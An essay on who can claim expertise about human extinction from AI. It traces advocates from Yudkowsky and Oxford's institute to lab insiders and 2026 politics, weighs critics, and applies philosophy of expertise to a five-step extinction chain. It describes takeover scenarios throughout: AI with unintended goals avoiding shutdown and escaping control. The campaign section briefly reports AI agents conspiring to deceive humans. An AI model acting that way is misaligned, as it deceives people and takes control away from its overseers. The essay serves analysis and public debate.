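# Who counts as an expert on extinction risk from AI: sources of credibility and charges of overstated expertise

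## Who has warned of extinction from AI, and on what grounds they were believed

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Most people who warn of it describe the same scenario, in which companies build a system far more capable than humans, the system pursues goals nobody intended, and people cannot stop it.

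In 2000, hardly anyone outside a few email lists worried about extinction from AI. In September 2026, the President of the United States was calling the warnings a "HOAX", while both candidates in a close Senate race wanted AI development to slow down. Over those years, the people making the argument changed more than the argument did. The first advocates could say only that they had thought about the problem when few others had. Later ones could point to a post at Oxford, a famous scientific career or a job inside an AI company. Each of these gives the public a different reason to listen.

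### Mailing lists and a small institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, started out in the transhumanist movement, whose followers want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. On 1 January 2000 he posted "The Plan to Singularity" to three transhumanist mailing lists, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That July he and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned to that problem, which researchers now call alignment. MIRI today describes extinction as the default outcome and wants AI development to stop.

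People who believed Yudkowsky in those years relied almost entirely on his argument. He held no academic post, and most mainstream thinkers did not expect AI to advance quickly, so few established researchers checked his reasoning.

In November 2006 a group of academics and amateurs started the blog Overcoming Bias, and the forum LessWrong later grew out of it. The people who gathered there became the rationalist community. They study common errors in human reasoning and try to put probabilities on their beliefs, and many of them learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky's writing. The rationalists overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and careers. It took shape at Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and focused at first on poverty in the developing world. Many of its members later adopted longtermism, the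 view that protecting the long-run future is the key moral priority of the present, and the movement's donors became early and large funders of work on AI safety.

### The Oxford years

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had also spent the 1990s on transhumanist mailing lists, gave the worry academic respectability by founding the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the tiny staff worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement and felt obliged to write recognisably academic papers. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophes and included Yudkowsky on the programme.

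The following year Bostrom began a book about existential risks of every kind. The chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a New York Times bestseller. The book drew on two ideas that Bostrom and his colleagues had turned from forum discussions into academic papers. According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with quite different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off.

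Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book, and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, thought it was the best thing he had seen on the subject. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, gave the institute £13.3 million as part of what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty.

The Oxford name, though, was weaker evidence than it looked. The institute began because of a donor's interest, and its host faculty never warmed to it. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, quotes a don from another department whose impression was that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool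 ideas that could improve the world". This doesn't make Bostrom's argument wrong, but a minister or an editor would have been mistaken to assume from the Oxford name that the university's philosophers and computer scientists had examined and approved it.

The institute had real scholarship to show as well. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers in its first twenty months or so, when human enhancement was still its main subject. Later its members published at AI conferences, partly because practitioners doubted that there was any science in AI safety. Jan Leike, after a period at the institute, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers, and every major language model now depends on it. (Both histories come from friendly quarters. Sandberg warns that his is not unbiased, and Ough's magazine discloses that it takes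 money from the institute's biggest donor.)

Oxford froze the institute's hiring in 2020 and closed it on 16 April 2024. Between those dates, the cryptocurrency fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, a patron of effective altruism, turned out to be based on fraud, and a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. Bostrom apologised, and the university investigated and told him that it did not consider him a racist. By the time the institute closed, its alumni were working in governments, think tanks and the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

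### Famous scientists, then insiders

Eminent scientists had started publicly supporting the warnings while Bostrom was still writing. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) gives the sequence of events. In 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a widely noticed article on the danger with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the only AI researcher among the four. Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute that spring, and Musk gave it $10 million for research.

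Despite this attention, AI safety was still not an established science in 2021. *AI Development for the Public Interest*, published that year, described it as a "nascent research community" with workshops at the big AI conferences but no conference of its own.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought a new audience to warnings of extinction from AI, and in 2023 new people began giving them. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his part in developing modern AI, left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The magazine Asterisk introduced a guide to the field by saying that AI safety was "starting to go mainstream", and added that people who had worked on it for over a decade still disagreed strongly. *Big Picture AI Safety*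 (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, also found disagreement. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but more resisted it than the interviewer had expected. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that experts disagreed even within the community that took the danger most seriously.

From 2024, new warnings came from people who had worked closely with advanced AI. Current and former employees of OpenAI and other frontier labs published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, could report what the models did in those tests. Forecasters offered dates and scenarios, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The same year, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book, *If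 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The older grounds for credibility remained alongside the new ones. A reader in 2025 could find the same conclusion in the work of a philosopher, a Nobel laureate, a former lab employee and a self-taught writer, though their opinions may not have been independent.

### The campaign of 2026

In late summer 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and within days the subject entered electoral politics. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, finds it odd that a junior employee caused such a reaction with claims that others had made for years. Events at the time may partly explain the reaction. Jill Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, links calls for more oversight from the heads of the AI companies to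 a series of hacks in which AI agents had conspired to deceive humans.

On 10 September, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a pause in AI development, warning that AI "could mean the demise of humanity" (Common Dreams, *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*, 2026). Two days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down, and Musk and Altman agreed. El-Sayed's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, also asked for a slowdown on 14 September. President Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins with AI wins." On 18 September Gavin Newsom, the Governor of California, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight and "kill switches". The worry had also spread to people outside the field. *Parents confront a new fear*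 (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who read the insiders' posts on her way home from the school run and stopped abruptly in the street.

The autumn's politics don't show what the public thinks about extinction risk from AI. At a New York rally that Colvin describes, the crowd cheered a promise to ban data centers, and no speaker directly mentioned the wider risks of AI. After the November midterms, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cited a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. They were writing in *AISN #85*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group. The poll question didn't separate concern about electricity bills from fear of extinction, and larger shares of voters named corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks themselves think it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results.

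### The critics

Some of the sharpest critics of extinction warnings also think AI is dangerous. Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics community, who focus mainly on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse, have long argued with the AI safety community, which worries mainly about catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use the name "distraction argument" for the ethicists' main complaint, that speculation about unlikely disasters draws money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. The safety community complains in turn that engineers cannot build a demand for "justice" into a model.

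To measure how separate the two camps are, Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and mapped who wrote with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. But about half of those authors had keywords from both camps in their work, so the camps are less separate than the collaboration figure suggests.

A harsher version of the ethics critique attacks the origins of the safety movement. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven ideologies, among them transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace the bundle back to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on their account and objects that the frontier labs wrote their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consulting the communities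 affected. The people involved do overlap, since Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Sandberg were all once on the same Extropian mailing list. That overlap can show where the idea came from and whose interests it may have neglected, but not whether a very capable AI could escape human control. Torres has also adopted methods from the other side. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres announces plans for an institute to oppose these ideologies, appeals for funders and hopes to influence newly elected members of Congress.

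Other sceptics doubt the proposed mechanism for extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, has for years rejected the idea that AI is on course to threaten humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety, which means making systems work properly, from AI doom. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, argued in 2019 that companies could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of specialised services, with little need for a single system that has goals of its own.

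Officials and investors who favour fast development object to the advocates on different grounds. Trump says he worries about losing America's lead over China, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths. Some of this side's influence is financial. AI companies spent millions in 2026 to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had championed an AI safety bill, and he lost his congressional primary.

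These critics agree on very little, but two charges against the advocates recur. The first is that the advocates know less than they claim, because they turn a chain of guesses about machines that nobody has built into confident predictions, or carry authority over from a subject they do understand. The second is that their influence comes from something other than knowledge, such as rich donors, a university's name or a story that flatters the industry. Ball makes the second charge. He thinks journalists assumed that the people making the technology must know best, and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, which found a small, close-knit group that relied heavily on trust and reputation and had outsized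 influence on policy.

Either charge can be true without the other, because an advocate's funding does not determine how good their evidence is.

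## What would make someone an expert on an event that has never happened

Critics who say that advocates know less than they claim have some standard in mind for how much a person should know. For most subjects, that standard doesn't need to be spelled out. A heart surgeon has operated on hearts, and a hospital can count how many patients lived. Nobody has comparable experience of human extinction, so the standard has to come from a more general account of expertise. Philosophers and sociologists have argued for decades about what expertise is, mostly without AI in mind.

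### What epistemic standing is

Epistemic standing is a speaker's claim to be believed because of what they know or can find out. It belongs to a particular person on a particular question, and it depends on who is listening. According to the philosopher Jäger (2022) in *Epistemic Authority*, A is an epistemic authority for S, on a given subject at a given time, if two conditions hold. S must correctly believe that A is able and prepared to help S find out what S wants to know, and A must have that ability because A is in a substantially better position to know than S.

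A listener may want a true belief or may want to understand, and someone who can provide one can't always provide the other. A person can also be an authority for someone without being an expert. A grandmother who knows little zoology can still be an authority for her grandson on how fish breathe. But the gap between them must be substantial, so someone who gets 80% of answers right is not normally an authority for someone who gets 78%.

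People easily mistake fame and influence for expertise. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes the objective expert, who has the knowledge, from the reputational expert, who is widely believed to have it. A senator who quotes a book on the evening news may raise its author's reputation without adding to what the author knows.

Sincerity doesn't establish competence, though an advocate who gives up a salary to deliver a warning makes a strong impression. Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, divides people who wrongly pose as authorities into charlatans, who don't believe they are competent, and quacks, who mistakenly believe they are. Proof that an advocate is sincere therefore rules out only the charlatan. Honesty still matters, because Jäger also requires an authority to use their competence reliably for the listener's benefit. An engineer who understood a model's test results perfectly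 and lied about them would be an expert, but not an authority for anyone who believed the lie.

A correct prediction does not make someone an expert, since a person could toss a coin to decide whether AI will kill everyone and turn out to be right. The philosopher Ballantyne (2018) argues in *Epistemic Trespassing* that an expert can also be wrong. His example is Isaac Newton, who held many mistaken views but was still an expert on the physics of his day because he had enough of the evidence and the skill to weigh it. Goldman's main definition is stricter. It requires a large body of true beliefs on a field's central questions, so a person who turns out to be largely wrong about them was never an expert in the full sense. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, for someone who knows the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Nobody yet knows who is right about extinction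 from AI, so for now only the weaker sense or Ballantyne's definition can be applied.

### Choosing between experts from outside

A legislator who hears two specialists contradict each other can try to judge either the issue or the specialists. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, judging the issue is unpromising because the specialists' training gives them too great an advantage. Goldman therefore lists five kinds of evidence for judging the specialists: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

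Arguments are of limited help to laypeople, who usually can't check the premises. But they can watch how specialists respond to each other. If one specialist answers every point and the other never manages to, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman is much warier of quick, smooth answers, which a well-coached witness can also give. Someone who has debated extinction from AI for twenty years will answer quickly whether or not their conclusion is true.

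Agreement among experts is easy to overcount. Suppose that Ann believes a hypothesis H, and it turns out that Bob believes it too. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the weight of their two beliefs together is a product:

[P(Ann believes H | H true) ÷ P(Ann believes H | H false)] × [P(Bob believes H | Ann does, H true) ÷ P(Bob believes H | Ann does, H false)]

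If Bob is a disciple who believes whatever Ann believes, he is certain to agree with her whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if he follows her only 40% of the time, provided he is no more likely to follow her when she is right. Suppose Ann is four times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Her belief should then move a listener from even odds to 80%. Agreement from an equally reliable and fully independent Bob would raise that to 94%, but agreement from Bob the disciple, or from a thousand more disciples, would leave it at 80%. Bob's agreement can still count if he learned of the idea from Ann, provided he looks for flaws she missed and would have dropped the idea if he had found one.

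Goldman holds that credentials also rest on agreement, because examiners certify that a candidate has mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder understands machine learning, but little evidence that the holder can judge how a government would react to a rogue system.

Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can bias experts. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks a bias shared by a whole field matters more, because it is harder for an outsider to detect. Researchers competing for money might, for instance, habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, and a layperson who sought a second opinion within the field would hear the same overstatement.

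Track records may be the layperson's best evidence of expertise. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't assess it now, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. Astronomers who keep getting such predictions right must know something that others don't, and a layperson can then reasonably extend some trust to the people they train. Predictions of human extinction can't be checked this way. If one comes true, nobody will be left to confirm it, and if extinction hasn't happened by the predicted date, the forecaster can postpone the date. Advocates can build a track record on nearer-term questions, but not on extinction itself, so there are no proven experts on it whose students a layperson could trust on that basis.

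### Doing the work, discussing it and trespassing

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) point out that governments often have to make decisions before scientists reach a consensus. This problem led them to seek a rule that would recognize knowledgeable people without certificates as experts, but not everybody. Their "experience-based experts" have specialist skills that no degree records and belong to small specialist groups, so the term doesn't cover the general public.

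Collins and Evans also distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may learn to follow their disputes and ask good questions but still be unable to do the laboratory work. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their later classification, lists several lower levels. Knowing how a bishop moves is "beer-mat knowledge" and doesn't make anyone a chess player. Popular understanding is good enough only for settled science. Above that is knowledge from reading a field's own literature, which can leave the reader unaware of what the field considers important. A clever outsider who had read every paper on AI alignment but never talked to anyone who worked on it might still be at that level.

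It is hard to say what work an expert on extinction would do, because nobody has experience in causing human extinction or in saving humanity from an AI. People do have contributory expertise (the skill to do a field's work) in training models, breaking into networks and containing epidemics, but these are different jobs.

Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, the chemist with two Nobel prizes who promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. But he thinks trespassing is also common among careful researchers, because so many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a good answer takes evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers can all help explain what caused the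 mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. The question of whether AI will cause another mass extinction is at least as hybridized.

Ballantyne argues that experts who notice they are trespassing on another field should lower their confidence unless they have a defence. They might show that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, or that their own evidence settles the matter. He thinks both are rare, and that it would be odd for a debate to continue if someone had conclusive evidence. The more tempting defence is that general skills, such as critical thinking, carry over. Psychologists have tested this for a century, with mixed results. In one experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had first heard an explanation of how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. In another, people who had solved a puzzle about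 medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. Skills seem to transfer when two problems share a structure and the person knows it, but an expert new to a field often can't tell whether its problems share a structure with familiar ones.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient. They think trespassers often have the relevant skills and evidence, but that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. The economics writer Noah Smith objects to the whole idea in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, published on Noahpinion. He takes Ballantyne to be telling people to stay in their lane and asks who gets to draw the lanes. That is a good question, but Smith's reading is a little unfair, since Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require trespassing and recommends doing it with people from the other field.

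In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) describes how scientists pick out certain qualities of science in order to place rival activities outside it. They stand to gain authority, jobs and freedom from political interference. One of his cases is John Tyndall, who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and saw both the clergy and engineers as rivals. The clergy claimed authority over nature, and Tyndall encouraged a proposal, never carried out, to make one hospital the focus of national prayer and compare its death rates before and after. Engineers were rivals because many Britons believed that practical men had built the steam engine without any help from science. Gieryn finds that scientists present science as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, depending on which description best sets it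 apart from the competitor at hand.

A machine learning researcher who dismisses talk of extinction as philosophy is doing boundary-work, and so is a safety researcher who dismisses a critic for not knowing the alignment literature. Each defines expertise in a way that includes themselves. That is a reason to examine their definitions closely, but some exclusions are justified, and Tyndall had good grounds for wanting to keep the clergy out of the study of cholera.

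### The claim in five steps

Researchers can study the dinosaurs' extinction through bones and layers of rock, but an extinction that hasn't happened leaves no such evidence, and people who study it never find out whether they were right. Some expertise is still possible. Goldman mentions the Moon landing as a feat that rightly persuaded the public that rocket scientists knew what they were doing. Before the landing, engineers had fired engines and tracked orbits many times, so they were experts on parts of the task before anyone could be an expert on the whole. The claim that AI will cause extinction also has parts on which people might have expertise.

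| Step | What would have to be true | Who knows something about it | What they have to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Companies build AI that outperforms people at most things that bring power | Machine learning researchers, model evaluators, economists | Tests of current models, trends in computing and investment |
| Goals | The AI pursues something its makers did not intend | Machine learning researchers, philosophers | Experiments on current models, arguments about more capable ones |
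| Failure of control | People cannot detect, correct or switch off the AI | Security engineers, machine learning researchers | Real intrusions, accidents, staged attacks |
| Lethality | The result is the death of everyone | Biologists, epidemiologists, weapons specialists | Past pandemics and wars, which left survivors |
| Human response | Governments, companies and the public fail to stop it in time | Political scientists, economists, historians | Past crises and arms races |

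The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its five steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Someone who puts every step at 80% ends up with 33%, while someone who puts every step at 50% ends up with 3%. Moderate disagreement at each step therefore produces a tenfold difference in the final estimate. Whatever the estimators' professions, most of the steps fall outside them.

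Sceptics have argued that a failure at any point in this chain "would negate the apocalypse". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey written against the sceptics, quotes this argument and replies that AI already does harm and that the danger grows as machines become more sophisticated. This reply is weak because present harm doesn't show that any of the later steps will happen. A better reply is that the steps aren't independent. If an AI were capable enough to outwit its makers, they would be more likely to lose control of it, and the human response would probably be more likely to fail too. There may also be several routes to extinction, in which case blocking one isn't enough. Dividing any claim into more steps can also make it look improbable if the probability of each step isn't raised to match.

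The same survey quotes a more basic objection from Michael Littman, a computer scientist, who said in 2015 that proposing specific safety mechanisms was like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars." On this view, there was nothing yet to be an expert on. The objection is now much weaker for questions about capability and goals, because researchers have working AI agents to experiment on, but it has weakened less for lethality, which nobody can test by experiment.

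In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote a Bloomberg column about who, if anyone, is qualified to judge extinction risk from AI, and quoted from it in a Marginal Revolution post, *Who are the real AI experts?* He pointed out that national security specialists study how destructive acts spread through a society, and asked, "How many of them have resigned from the establishment to become AI Cassandras?" He implied that hardly any had. But their silence is evidence against the risk only if they had examined it and found little cause for concern, and Cowen doesn't show that they had.

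Cowen's stronger argument is that people's views on AI mostly follow from their priors, the beliefs they held before looking at any evidence, "if only because they have nowhere else to turn." His own priors include that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that intelligence is not the dominant factor in social affairs and that intellectuals easily talk themselves into doom. Many critics of AI start from the opposite assumptions, so he asks who the experts are on which priors are more realistic.

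No profession covers that whole question, but some are qualified to answer parts of it. Historians and economists can check how robust decentralised societies have been, which is relevant to how humans would respond. Cowen also believes that even very impressive AIs probably won't have all the skills needed to destroy or enslave people, but that claim is mostly about AI capability, which is as far outside an economist's field as a physicist's.

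### Four witnesses

Suppose a committee of legislators wants to know how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2050. A model builder who trains large systems at an AI company says 20%. A philosopher who has written about the danger for fifteen years says 60%. A superforecaster (someone selected for measured accuracy on short-range forecasting questions) says 1%. A security engineer whom companies hire to break into their networks says 5%. Averaging these answers, which gives 21.5%, would treat all four people as equally well informed about everything.

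The model builder has contributory expertise on capability and some on goals, since she has watched training produce behaviour that nobody asked for. She has no special knowledge of pandemics or government, and most of her 20% estimate depends on such things. Her job also gives her a stake in the question, though it isn't obvious whether this pushes her estimate up or down.

The argument is what the philosopher knows best. In Goldman's weak sense he may be the most expert person in the room, because he can report what every side has said and where each objection leads. If he has spent those years among engineers, he may also have interactional expertise in machine learning. Jäger uses the term "Socratic authority" for people who may lack the answer themselves but can improve other people's understanding of a question. The philosopher could do that for the committee by pointing out, say, that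 the model builder has assumed without saying so that a system with odd goals would also hide them. None of these kinds of expertise gives his 60% estimate special weight.

The superforecaster is the only witness whose estimates other people have scored. But those scores come from questions that resolved within months or a few years, so the committee would need a reason to think the skill carries over to extinction risk. The security engineer, who left school at eighteen, is the witness most likely to be excluded by boundary-work, because a committee that equates expertise with doctorates might never have invited her. She is an experience-based expert on the failure of control. She gets constant feedback, since an attack either works or doesn't, and she knows how often a company's official safeguards turn out to be switched off. But the attackers she has faced have mostly been human, and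 a far more capable opponent might or might not pose the same kind of problem.

Nobody on the panel knows much about lethality or about how governments behave in a crisis, so two of the five steps are uncovered, and the committee couldn't tell this from the four numbers. It would learn more by asking each witness about one step and letting them assume the rest. For example, it could ask one witness whether a company could hold a system this capable if the system existed and tried to get out. Ballantyne regards such conditional claims as a legitimate way for experts to stay inside their own field. The committee should also ask what the witnesses have read. If the other three had all said 60% because they trusted the philosopher's book, the four answers would reflect only his opinion.

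### No experts, but not equals either

By Goldman's standard, probably nobody is an expert on extinction from AI. He requires an expert to know more than most people about a subject and also to hold a substantial body of truths about it. Nobody can show that they meet the second requirement for the whole chain of steps that would lead to extinction.

Some people's guesses about extinction risk from AI are better than others', even though no one is an expert on it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes experts, who must cross an absolute threshold, from authorities, who only have to be well ahead of the particular person asking. Someone who thinks that programmers write an AI's behaviour line by line will make mistakes about its goals that a model builder won't. Knowledgeable people are also better at recognising which questions are still open, which Ballantyne counts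 as part of expertise.

Their advantage in estimating the probability of extinction may be small. Suppose the model builder could prove that the capability step is certain to happen. If the other four steps together might have any probability from 1% to 50%, the probability of extinction could still be anywhere in that range. So while the committee should trust her a great deal about what the next models will do, it should not trust her much more than anyone else about whether humanity will survive them.

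The shortage of experts also affects confident sceptics, because "it will never happen" is an answer to the same question, which spans several fields and has no past cases to study. A sceptic can defend that answer by showing that one step is close to impossible, which is less work than establishing all five, but this requires expertise on that step.

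## Pioneers without credentials, and how far to defer to them

Eliezer Yudkowsky has no credentials and has not built a working AI system, but he has been thinking about dangerous AI for longer than almost anyone. Many people in the AI safety community have deferred to him for that reason, moving their beliefs towards his without checking the whole argument. Some of the most careful arguments against deferring to him come from the same community.

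### What Yudkowsky claims to know

Yudkowsky doesn't usually ask for deference. He has published his reasoning at great length and often warned people against taking things on trust. But he claims to understand the problem better than nearly everyone else, and he has a theory about why people reject such claims from someone like him.

Yudkowsky set out the theory in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when a person can reasonably expect to do better than recognised authorities. *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a dialogue that supplements the book, is set in 2010, when he was starting a Harry Potter story in his spare time. His younger self gives the story a 10% chance of enormous success. Pat Modesto, a critic who knows the fan fiction world well, puts the chance at 0.1% and considers that generous. Pat objects that Yudkowsky has never written Harry Potter fan fiction, has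 asked no one who has for advice, and hasn't even read all the original books. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He thinks Pat's probabilities measure how respectable a writer is and have little to do with the writing. In real life, the story collected more reviews than any of the other 500,000 or so Harry Potter stories on its site.

The dialogue is effective, but Yudkowsky wrote most of it in 2014, when he already knew how the story had done. If a thousand first-time authors had each claimed a 10% chance of writing the most-reviewed story, at most one could have succeeded, and Pat would have been right about the other 999.

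Pat also asks why Yudkowsky can't explain where his 10% comes from. "Because I have private information, frankly," he answers, since only he knows what book he has in mind. He says he knows things he can't put into words, and offers his earlier essays as a sign that this knowledge is good too. It may be, since skilled people often can't explain their skill. But Pat replies that amateur physicists with worthless theories report the same experience. The story itself finally set Yudkowsky apart from them, because readers could judge it as soon as he published it, but they have nothing similar to judge in a forecast of extinction.

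Five years later, Yudkowsky predicted something much worse, with far more confidence. He calls *AGI Ruin* (2022) a "poorly organized list of individual rants". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) *AGI Ruin* mainly argues that engineers normally learn by failing, but nobody would survive the first serious failure with a machine able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable in principle. In MIRI's later edition, he guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a safe superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, he is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone. He says he would accept a powerful AI that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

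He is equally hard on the people who might correct him. He writes that the AI safety field is "not making real progress" and couldn't recognise progress if it happened, so another billion dollars would buy mostly noise. In the 2022 text he adds that he worked these problems out without anyone prompting him, that people who proved their genius in fields with quick feedback may do less well in this one, and that nobody becomes a core researcher by reading his list and agreeing with it. Each remark has some merit, but together they rule out credentials, the verdict of other specialists and the agreement of readers as ways of checking him. Gieryn's term boundary-work applies here as much as it does to professors' remarks about amateurs.

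### A charity evaluator looks at the institute

Holden Karnofsky was one of the first outsiders to assess Yudkowsky's group systematically. He had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept suggesting the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

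The institute's supporters tried to supply the endorsements it lacked. In an exchange with Karnofsky (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right", but Karnofsky was not persuaded.

Karnofsky (2012) laid out his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute hoped to build an AI with a supposedly friendly goal, but he thought such an AI would be extremely dangerous if the theory behind it contained any mistake. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer design, the "tool" AI, which would work out an answer and display it, as a map program displays a route, and leave any action to people. He found the institute's disaster scenario much more specific than its proponents seemed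 to realise.

Karnofsky then turned to the institute's staff, in a part of the essay that readers reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. GiveWell normally looked at what a charity had already achieved, but the institute's mission had no precedent, so he had to judge the staff's general competence. He saw few impressive endorsements, little effort to seek feedback from the world, and a belief in the group's own superior rationality that he considered poorly grounded. Goldman's tests for laypeople rely on much the same evidence, and the institute did badly on them.

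Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and said the complaints were either correct, especially those about past organisational competence, or wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky counted this response significantly in the institute's favour. Yudkowsky defended the substance, replying that a program searching through vast numbers of possible plans needs some standard for selecting which ones to show people, so the problem of giving it the right goals comes back.

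Karnofsky later came to treat AI as a leading priority and wrote a document about why he had been slow to do so. By 2022 he was arguing in public that AI could defeat humanity. According to the newsletter Future Matters, he argued that this wouldn't require superintelligence. He reasoned that any company able to train a system with roughly human abilities would probably have enough computers to run hundreds of millions of copies for a year, and that so many copies could be a threat.

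Yudkowsky deserves credit for recognising the importance of the subject long before Karnofsky gave it priority. But Karnofsky made his later argument without relying on the sudden leap to superhuman intelligence that Yudkowsky had expected, and without retracting the complaints about the institute's competence that its own director had accepted. It would have been a mistake to ignore AI in 2012 because of those complaints, but not necessarily a mistake to decline to fund the institute.

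### Garfinkel's case against special deference

In April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay saying that humanity was almost certain to die and could at best die with dignity. It contained few new arguments but alarmed many readers. Two months later Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He worried that newcomers were frightening themselves by relying on one man's judgment, and that this could lead to bad decisions about money and careers. He had already complained of too much deference in the community in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*.

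Garfinkel begins with two good reasons to defer to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and he and Bostrom did the most to develop and popularise the first arguments about it. Garfinkel then weighs Yudkowsky's past predictions against these reasons.

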